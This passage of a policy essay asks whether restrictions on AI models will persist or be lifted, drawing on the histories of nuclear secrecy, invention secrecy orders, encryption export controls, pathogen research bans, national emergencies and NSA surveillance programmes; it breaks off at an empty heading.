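As a second illustration, also with invented numbers, suppose officials start with no restrictions, then each year lift a fixed share of those in force and add 20 new ones. If they lift 2% a year, about 183 restrictions are in force after ten years, and the total keeps rising towards 1,000, where the 2% lifted each year would equal the 20 added. If they lift 20% a year, about 89 are in force after ten years and the total levels off at 100.

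Now suppose that every restriction is justified when officials adopt it, and that each year the danger passes for 20% of those still needed. Officials who review everything promptly would have about 89 restrictions after ten years, all of them necessary. Officials who lift only 2% of their restrictions each year would have 183, about 94 of them obsolete. In the long run, 900 of their 1,000 restrictions would be obsolete. Those 900 would be ratchets that resulted from too little review, even though nobody exaggerated a danger or adopted an unnecessary rule.

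Officials could also limit the total by adopting fewer restrictions, but this is a poor substitute for review. If they lifted only 2% of restrictions a year, they would have to adopt 2 a year instead of 20 to reach a long-run total of 100. In this example, they would be refusing 18 justified restrictions each year.

No one has counted AI restrictions reliably enough to estimate the real rate of removal. The controls on AI models adopted since 2023 have mostly ended quickly, so they look more like the 20% case. The Pentagon's list of foreign universities has grown with successive updates, so it looks more like the 2% case.

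### When the opposing forces win

Industry lobbying works best when a restriction places a large, immediate burden on a few organised companies that can reach the person who decides. Anthropic was in that position in June, but a graduate student who drops a research topic because its legal status is unclear is not, and may never tell anyone. The researchers who boycotted NeurIPS were unusual in having the same kind of leverage as Anthropic.

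A restriction can be defeated without much lobbying if its harm appears quickly and people can see that the restriction caused it. The shutdown of Anthropic's models affected customers within hours. The loss of research takes years to become visible, and by then nobody can separate the effect of one rule from everything else that happened.

Rivalry with China is used to argue both for and against restrictions. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned during the Anthropic dispute that slower American releases would give ground to China, according to the Mondaq article. The senators argued that customers who can't rely on American models will switch to Chinese ones. They wrote that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown, though other news may have contributed.

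Rivalry also led to the chip controls and the restrictions on university partnerships. It tends to loosen rules on what American companies sell and tighten rules on what Chinese institutions receive. Other governments may add to the tightening. Military Times reports that in September Britain ordered its universities to stop working with the China General Technology Research Institute, which its security services believe is a front for espionage. Beijing denies this.

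A change of government can remove several restrictions at once, as it did in 2025. New leaders are most likely to remove a rule that they associate with their opponents and that burdens their own supporters. A restriction that both parties support, such as the ban on Pentagon-funded research with listed Chinese universities, can survive any number of elections. Elections also come years apart, and the administration that repealed Biden's controls had imposed its own within 17 months of taking office.

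These forces may also remove a restriction that is still needed. On security grounds alone, the case for review before release is stronger for open models, because their release can't be undone. The White House reportedly exempted them as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Officials may have good evidence that today's American open models are too weak to matter, but they haven't published any. The exemption deserves the same scrutiny as a restriction.

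## What happened when nuclear physics, cryptography and pathogen research were controlled?

Controls on AI models are too recent to show how officials use restrictions over decades, but nuclear physics, cryptography and pathogen research have longer records. In all three fields, the American government limited what scientists could publish or study, and the limits expanded over time. Officials later removed some of them, but rarely because anyone had measured the danger again.

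### Nuclear physics: secret unless released

According to Mark and Scher, physicists started nuclear secrecy themselves, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, by withholding results such as the graphite measurement of 1940. The Army then ran the wartime bomb project in secret, and after the war Congress had to decide how much of that secrecy to keep.

The bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 originally had a section headed "Dissemination of Information". In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and by the time the bill passed, the heading was "Control of Information". The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the uranium or plutonium for them, and using such material to generate power. Data stayed in the category unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would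 do no harm.

The "born secret" rule defines secret information by its subject, because its drafters couldn't list discoveries that nobody had made yet. It applies regardless of who makes the discovery, so a physicist with no clearance and no government funding can produce information that she may not legally share.

Around 1970, KMS, a private company in Michigan, began working on laser fusion. The Atomic Energy Commission treated the company's own ideas as Restricted Data and let it continue only under a contract that imposed the government's secrecy rules. In *Restricted Data* (2021), the fullest account of the system, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes nuclear secrecy as something scientists, officials and companies fought over from the start, not an inevitable result of the bomb.

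Controls on nuclear information first loosened because Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, and the companies needed information about reactors to do so. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the Restricted Data category but let companies apply for permits to see the data. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep reviewing what it could release. Much of the science of civilian reactors became public around the time of a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955.

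The end of the Cold War brought another round of openness. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 unannounced nuclear tests, and in 1995 President Clinton ordered that most secret records become public automatically after 25 years. Restricted Data was exempt, but it was scattered through the files of agencies that did not always recognise it.

Congress partly reversed course in 1998 and 1999, amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs. Two amendments, named after Senators Jon Kyl and Trent Lott, made agencies search old records page by page for nuclear secrets unless a file was highly unlikely to contain any, and recheck files that were already open to the public. The Energy Department did find nuclear secrets in these open files, though on a small fraction of the pages it examined. The searches also delayed the release of a great many papers that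 had nothing to do with weapons.

Mark and Scher suggest that the success of nuclear secrecy may be indirect. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but there is no widely publicised report of a terrorist group or other private body having one. That record is impressive, but it is better evidence for guarding materials than for restricting papers. A terrorist group's main obstacle is getting enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes factories that only governments have built. Secrecy also failed to keep much of the American design from spies, who passed it to the Soviet Union before it tested a bomb in 1949.

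### Secrecy orders on inventions

Patent secrecy is another wartime practice that continued, and the figures for it are much better. The government first imposed secrecy orders on patent applications in the First World War and revived them in the Second. *Invention Secrecy Act*, an encyclopaedia article, reports that officials rescinded 6,575 wartime orders after 1945, but nearly 2,400 were in force again by 1951.

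The United States was then about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, which would have ended the wartime power and released the secret applications. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes how Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to continue the power after the war, reasoning that people develop many militarily useful inventions in peacetime. The act made a temporary wartime power permanent. The country was still in danger, however, because it was fighting in Korea and the Soviet Union had atomic bombs.

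The Patent Office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends possible matches to a defence agency, which decides whether disclosure would harm national security. The current list is itself classified. The 1971 version, which the Federation of American Scientists obtained, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Later versions were released almost entirely blacked out, so inventors can't know in advance what might lead to a secrecy order.

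Each order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the Patent Office's yearly figures, and the group's older bulletins add figures for two earlier years.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4,942 | 108 | 81 | not given |
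| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Officials rescinded 81 orders in 2006, and only 81 in the five years from 2020 to 2024 combined. The more recent figure is about 0.3% of the orders in force per year, far below even the slower rate of 2% a year in the earlier illustration of how restrictions accumulate. Each order expires after a year unless it is renewed, but the agency that wanted the order decides whether to renew it. An inventor can petition and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, usually without knowing what made the invention dangerous.

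The total has sometimes fallen, as it did from 5,909 in 1993 to 4,915 in 2005, which fits a threat that shrank after the Cold War. The recent growth may also have an innocent explanation. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, none was imposed on a private inventor, and 145 were of the mildest type, which limits export but lets the owner disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) reports 6,543 orders in force for 2025, with 18 new ones on private inventors. Because the inventions are secret, outsiders can't tell how many of those orders still protect anything. The renewals may all be justified, though it would be surprising if almost no military invention ever became obsolete.

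There is some evidence that secrecy orders can hinder later innovation. At the National Academies workshop on research security, the researcher Bhaven Sampat described his work on the orders issued during the Second World War. They kept sensitive technology out of sight for a time, but companies responded by moving their research out of the restricted fields. In some areas the effects on innovation persisted into the 1960s, well after officials had lifted most of the orders. Lifting a restriction therefore doesn't bring back the research that people gave up because of it. Inventors can ask for compensation, but a House committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real".

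### Cryptography: a control that stopped working

Until the 1970s, almost all serious American work on codes took place inside the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method by which two strangers could agree on a secret key over an open line, and university research on cryptography grew quickly. The NSA had reason to worry that foreign governments might adopt better codes and that open research might expose weaknesses in codes already in use.

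In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, warning that authors who presented cryptography papers at its conferences might need an arms export licence. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the NSA denied having asked him to. His letter still led Hellman, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, to read out two papers that his students had been due to present at a conference that October.

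The next year the government imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners had designed in Seattle. The inventors went to the press, Davida's chancellor protested, and officials withdrew both orders within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, attributed the order on Davida to a mistake at a lower level of the agency. If so, the mistake became public because Davida's employer was willing to protest. Most inventors under secrecy orders work for the military or its contractors, employers with little reason to complain.

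Inman still wanted some control over what academics published. At the NSA's urging, the American Council on Education convened a study group, which proposed a compromise in 1981. Authors would send their papers to the agency, which could ask for changes, but they would remain free to publish. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. The review never became compulsory, and it mattered less as more of the research moved abroad.

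Export controls lasted much longer. Encryption software counted as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it overseas. The rule affected a few specialists in 1977 but anyone who sold a web browser by the mid-1990s, although its wording had hardly changed. A fixed computing threshold comes to cover more AI models in a similar way.

In practice, a company could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each added bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one 40-bit key in about eight days, using idle computers. Foreign customers could see that the American products offered to them were weak.

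The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in two steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which then allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Finding a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as finding a 40-bit key, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 2000 Commerce allowed companies to sell encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. It also allowed people to post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government.

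Commerce probably contributed most to this outcome. Software companies were losing foreign customers, banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and by 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had more than 250 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives. If the administration had waited for Congress, it would have risked losing all control of the issue.

The companies' best argument on security was that encryption was also available abroad. Lance Hoffman and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American law did little to hinder a foreign government that could buy strong encryption in Finland or Israel. Officials could reply, correctly, that most people use whatever comes with their software, so weak American defaults still left much traffic readable.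 But this meant that the rule mainly weakened the security of ordinary users.

Lawsuits affected the rules on publication more than the rules on product sales. The government first loosened encryption export controls before any appeals court had ruled. In May 1999, an appeals panel ruled in mathematician Daniel Bernstein's case that the licensing of source code was unconstitutional, and four months later the White House announced that it would loosen the controls again. The special treatment of public source code in the 2000 rules looks like a response to such cases, because the companies cared mainly about finished products.

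An outside review with access to secrets also had an influence. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had security clearances, recommended relaxing the export rules and concluded that the country could debate encryption policy without classified information. This weakened officials' claim that anyone who saw the secret evidence would agree with them.

The NSA had reason to fear the spread of strong encryption. Governments and criminals did adopt it, and police forces still complain about messages they can't read. Officials removed most of the restrictions even though the danger remained, because the restrictions no longer did much to reduce it. A test based only on the size of the danger would leave out this reason for lifting a control.

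The old rule also did harm long after it ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still supported the weakened "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, and that an attacker could make them use it, which left Americans as well as foreigners vulnerable.

### Pathogens: from terrorism to accidents

Controls on dangerous germs expanded after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 tightened the rules on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories had to register, and their staff had to pass background checks.

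More people published on anthrax and Ebola after the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act, although many microbiologists had expected the laws to drive people out of the field. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias and colleagues (2010) traced papers on both pathogens before and after the laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the rules, as a comparison. They found that the number of papers and newcomers also rose after 2002, and that American institutions collaborated more.

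They did find two signs of harm. Authors left select-agent research faster than before, which did not happen with the comparison bacterium, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding. The restrictions may not fully explain the higher cost, because the government greatly increased biodefence funding in the same years, and a field that suddenly receives much more money often produces fewer papers per dollar whatever the rules are. Even so, the study suggests that a restriction should not be judged by total output alone, because rising funding can make a field grow even while the restriction makes it much less efficient.

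The best-known dispute over publication began in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work.

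In March 2012 the board changed its position, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12–6 for Fouchier's. The revisions had made some of the danger look smaller, particularly by making clear that Fouchier's ferrets did not die when they caught the altered virus through the air. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help health workers recognise dangerous strains in nature, and officials had found no workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

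The advisers changed their advice within four months after looking at better evidence, which was a real correction. Meanwhile, the Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, and he eventually applied for one and got it. Export controls can therefore apply to an ordinary scientific paper, even in a country usually considered friendly to open science.

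The experiments still led to lasting rules. In March 2012 the US government ordered its funding agencies to review certain experiments with 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and in 2014 it extended similar duties to research institutions. By October 2014 the main worry had shifted from terrorism to accidents. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten smallpox vials, and that month the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

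The pause first stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later exempted 10 of them. It lasted a little over three years, until December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review of work likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. A broader policy, issued in May 2024 and due to take effect on 6 May 2025, combined the earlier policies and covered many more pathogens.

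### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (research that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways) and called for a new policy within 120 days. The COVID-19 pandemic had made such research much more controversial because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory.

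NIH searched its grants for work that might meet the order's definition. The health advocacy organisation Treatment Action Group counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of which concerned tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House obtained by the journal *Science*, NIH's deputy director flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis research was an unexpected target of the review. The disease kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Researchers often study how its bacterium becomes resistant to drugs, and a definition that includes making a germ drug-resistant can easily cover their work. Drug-resistant strains do need careful handling, but the review also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*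 (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. If that is correct, the review went beyond the danger it was meant to address.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. The director of NIH called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

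Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens. The new one applies to any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or materials, and whether it covers an experiment depends on what the experiment might lead to. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the change. He considers the earlier rules too narrow because no list can anticipate everything that biologists will discover. He adds that most of the seven categories already appeared in a 2004 expert report.

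Scientists can check a list, but they have to guess at consequences. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could turn out either too permissive or too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to chill research on infectious disease generally. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that shutting down such broad categories of work would impede the response to future outbreaks.

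A scientist must declare in writing whether a project could qualify as dangerous. If it might, a single independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. There is no penalty for abandoning a safe experiment, so scientists now have the same reason as officials to be too cautious.

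The policy also covers more than federally funded experiments. Universities that take federal life-science money must report dangerous work that others pay for. Institutions that take none are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and refusing may count against them if they ever apply for federal funding. The rules on publication are less strict, since precautions for an approved project can include notifying a journal before submission, but journals are asked only to consider extra review.

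Some of the policy's features limit the expansion of restrictions. Officials must review it at least every four years, and the independent body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The policy does not count outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. In August, NIH proposed a separate biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards, while removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. The current biosafety policy covers only genetic engineering.

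NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects paused until the agency issues its own guidance. NIH gave itself 120 days, which ran out in mid-November, although another passage of the government-wide policy allows 180. No guidance is known to have appeared by early December. The suspension was supposed to last until a policy was ready in September 2025, but it has now continued for 19 months without any published finding that a particular tuberculosis project was dangerous.

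### How AI resembles and differs from each

Supporters of AI research controls often compare AI to nuclear technology. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. The chip comparison works fairly well because advanced chips are expensive, few factories can make them, and officials can track them. The algorithm comparison is weaker. In 1946, most people who understood bomb design had worked for the government, and the information had few civilian uses. AI researchers are spread across companies and universities in many countries, and the methods that improve a dangerous model usually improve a harmless one too. A "born secret" rule for training methods would cover thousands of people who have never thought of their work as secret.

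In 1981, cryptographers were a small enough community that one agency could hope to review their papers before publication. Fischer and colleagues think AI has so many researchers that a similar scheme would be hard to run unless it covered only very specific subfields.

Cryptography is politically closer to AI. Private companies develop the technology, foreign customers want it, and export rules can restrict what Americans read and use. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 ended quickly for some of the same reasons that officials eventually relaxed encryption controls. But reproducing a frontier model takes enormous computing power, whereas a competent programmer in the 1990s could write strong encryption from a published description. Controls on model weights may therefore work for a while, even though controls on encryption software could not. How long depends on how soon foreign developers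 catch up, which officials could measure and publish.

The two technologies also do different kinds of harm. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and the government objected that it could no longer listen in. A model that finds and exploits software flaws can harm people who never chose to use it, so the case for some restriction is stronger than it was for encryption in a web browser.

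Of the three fields, pathogen research best matches the claims made about catastrophic risk from AI. A single mistake could be irreversible, the same experiment can help both attackers and defenders, and nobody can confidently calculate the probability of disaster. The rules have also changed in similar ways, with biology moving from lists of germs to seven outcomes and AI moving from a computing threshold to a test of hacking ability. But scientists can at least read and criticise the biology policy, even though it is vague.

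The means of control differ between pathogen research and AI, though. Most academic biologists depend on federal grants, so for them a funding ban is close to a ban on the research itself. A funding ban would barely affect the companies that build frontier models, so officials who want to restrict them have to use export law, contracts or informal pressure, as they did in 2026.

The new biology policy exempts purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology. Under the policy, a federally funded researcher may design a more transmissible virus on a computer but may not use federal money to make it. The exemption relies on the laboratory work needed to turn a design into a living virus, which gives officials a later chance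 to step in. Working cyberattack code written by a model can be used without any such step.

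## Do emergency and surveillance powers shrink again?

Patent secrecy outlasted two world wars, but officials gave up most encryption controls once those stopped working. Scholars disagree about which outcome is more typical of emergency powers.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case that expanded government powers persist in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew through two world wars and the Depression. According to the Independent Institute's summary, each crisis eroded some traditional barriers to government growth and left legacies that outlasted it.

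The theory has three premises. In a crisis, people want the government to act and are less inclined to resist it. The government then creates agencies, statutes and legal precedents, which have defenders by the time the crisis ends. People also get used to a larger government and come to think of it as proper. The F. A. Hayek Program, a research centre sympathetic to Higgs, stresses this last premise because in his account a crisis alone is not enough.

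Higgs's theory predicts that government shrinks only partly after a crisis and stays larger than it would have been without one. According to an Econlib encyclopedia entry on the theory, much of the wartime expansion ended with the wars, but each war left the government permanently larger. The entry gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

That level is hard to know. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing well before 1914. These examples are good evidence against crises as the main cause of big government. They matter less for restrictions on research, where the question is whether a particular power outlasts the reason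 for it. New York's rent controls could outlast their original reason even if war had no effect on the total size of government.

### Posner and Vermeule's reply

The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, argue that constitutional limits should relax in an emergency. They examine at length the objection that the limits will never tighten again, and find no convincing mechanism for such a ratchet.

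Posner and Vermeule question several explanations for why emergency powers might outlast an emergency. Inertia may make new powers hard to repeal, but it should protect existing liberties from those powers equally well. Precedent may preserve wartime powers, but a peacetime judge can hold that a wartime ruling applies only to war. They also doubt that people adapt to having less freedom. They add that a lasting power may be a good thing, because an attack can reveal that the country was poorly protected. Finally, they consider a "libertarian ratchet", in which liberties, rather than government powers, accumulate.

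Posner and Vermeule (2004) argue that people respond to danger, and that support for more security in exchange for a moderate loss of liberty may reflect "a simple recalculation of costs". Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain power in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule deny that democracy fails more often in emergencies than in normal times, and think courts are worse placed to correct the failures that do occur in emergencies. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they conclude that judges should defer during an emergency if the government has any rational basis for its actions.

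This theory predicts that powers will shrink when the danger does, though sometimes too much or too little. For that to happen, voters or legislators must learn that the danger has fallen, and they may not if the evidence is secret. Both theories predict that a power will last while the danger does, so the cases that help tell them apart are those in which the danger ended or the power turned out to do little.

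### Forty-seven emergencies

In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect (Becky Little, History.com). The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could also end an emergency by a vote the president could not veto, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) explains that ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two thirds of Congress.

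The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies that presidents had declared by 24 June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of these in the previous year, so at least 47 were in force. The status of ten more is unclear, mostly because the list shows neither a renewal nor a formal end. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives nearly the same number in force.

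Twenty-four of the 47 emergencies were more than 11 years old, and 12 were more than 20. The oldest, which blocks Iranian government property, dates from November 1979.

Of the 34 emergencies that had ended, presidents revoked 32, one expired, and Congress ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. President Biden had already planned to end that emergency a month later and signed the resolution, so Congress did not have to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed both resolutions.

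Emergencies now end more slowly than they used to. Of the 39 declared before 2006, 21 had ended by then, although new orders on the same subject replaced several of them. In the ten years to June 2026, the list gained 35 declarations and only ten emergencies ended, a rate of between 2% and 3% a year. The number clearly in force rose from 30 to 47 over the same period.

Much of this fits Posner and Vermeule's argument. Most of the emergencies are legal bases for sanctions, and the governments of Iran and North Korea still worry American officials. Presidents ended the emergencies over South Africa in 1991, Liberia in 2015 and Côte d'Ivoire in 2016, after political change in each country. Presidents may also use emergency declarations because they have no better statute for freezing a warlord's bank account.

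Other renewals are harder to explain by danger. President Obama ended the substantive provisions of the 2003 emergency on Iraq in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. Presidents also declared emergencies to keep export controls running when the underlying statute lapsed, most recently in August 2001. Congress replaced that statute in 2018 with the permanent law that Commerce later used against Anthropic. Trump still renewed the 2001 emergency again in August 2025, apparently because a few leftover provisions of the old statute depend on it.

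This September Trump extended the emergency that President Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but Truthout notes that earlier reports found no evidence of Congress doing this properly. Terrorists still threaten the United States, but Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official in the Bush administration, says nobody decided to make the related sanctions powers permanent. Officials kept renewing them because letting them lapse was "unthinkable", and later used them against problems their drafters did not have in mind, such as fentanyl.

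### How "relevant" came to cover everyone's telephone calls

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things" for a terrorism or espionage investigation. In 2006 Congress tried to tighten the provision by requiring reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. That May, the court began ordering telephone companies to give the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

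The government argued that the whole collection of call records was relevant, even though almost every record concerned people who had nothing to do with terrorism. It reasoned that terrorists' calls were somewhere in the collection, and that analysts could trace the connections only if the collection was complete. If a court accepts this argument, "relevant" excludes very little, because almost any large body of data might contain something useful.

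The NSA had already been collecting these records since late 2001 on the president's authority alone, so the 2006 order gave a secret emergency programme a regular legal basis. Each order lasted 90 days, and judges kept renewing them after hearing only the government's side. The court did not publish a full explanation of its reading of the law until September 2013. Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Members could read a classified account of the programme, but their constituents did not know it existed.

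In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders to journalists. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, responded that the exposed surveillance programmes had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members could see the classified evidence, then checked what the telephone programme had contributed.

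The board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. The government argued that the records also helped rule out domestic links to foreign plots, but the majority thought this benefit too small to justify a record of everyone's calls. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

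A federal appeals court in New York reached the same legal conclusion in May 2015, describing the government's reading of "relevant" as "unprecedented and unwarranted". The judges did not order an immediate halt, because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating it. The provision lapsed for a day before Congress restored it on 2 June in the USA FREEDOM Act. The act banned bulk collection, left the records with the telephone companies and made the NSA request those connected to a specific person, account or device.

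The narrower programme did not last either. It cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have, according to a later report by the same board. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 because of technical problems and its low value. In March 2020 Congress let Section 215 itself expire during a wider dispute over surveillance, and the law returned to its much narrower pre-2001 form, with an exception for investigations already under way.

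Higgs's account fits the years up to 2013 well, because a crisis measure acquired a statute, a court and annual funding, and covered nearly everyone. Posner and Vermeule can point out that legislators later cut the programme back once they learned that it did little, even though the Islamic State was then making terrorism seem more dangerous. But officials had not volunteered the information legislators needed, and the correction came after a leak, when the programme had already run for more than a decade.

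### Section 702 lapses, but the collection continues

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 to legalise a wiretapping programme begun after the 2001 attacks, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). The government also collects messages Americans send to these foreigners, and the FBI can search them without a warrant.

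Surveillance under Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to government figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), up from about 89,000 in 2013. The rule stayed mostly unchanged while its use grew. The growth may reflect more foreign threats, more online communication or an agency that found the power convenient.

When Congress renewed the section for two years in April 2024, it expanded the companies covered to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The Justice Department said it needed the change to reach a particular kind of provider that a court had ruled was not covered. It promised to use the new wording only for that kind of provider, but Congress did not write that limit into the law. Critics said the text could cover an ordinary commercial landlord.

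The same 2024 act tightened the FBI's procedures for searching Americans' messages. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The recorded drop is one of the largest contractions in American surveillance, but the count may be incomplete. Homeland Security Newswire reports in *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that a court, in a secret ruling, criticised agencies for using filtering tools to look up Americans without logging the searches.

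Congress failed to pass a long-term renewal of Section 702 this year. In April, House leaders could not pass either a five-year extension or the 18-month one that Trump wanted, and Congress adopted short extensions instead, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Senators used one of these votes to press for publication of the FISA court's latest opinion, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The House passed a three-year renewal on 29 April by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate voted 47–52 on 5 June against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

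Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, although nobody had found that the danger was over. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) attributes the collapse of talks on extending it to Trump's choice of a housing official, Bill Pulte, as acting director of national intelligence.

The lapse has changed little so far. In March the surveillance court had approved another year of collection, and the law lets an approval stay in force for its full term after the statute expires. The Brennan Center calculates that this one ends on 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection. He still wants a renewal soon, because companies might start refusing to comply. The government also says that more than 60% of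 the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702, which therefore has a much better claim to usefulness than the telephone programme had.

Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before Democrats take control of Congress in January, when a warrant requirement becomes more likely. Civil liberties groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. No renewal is known to have passed. By early December some lawmakers feared that the defence bill could fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

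### Powers that did end

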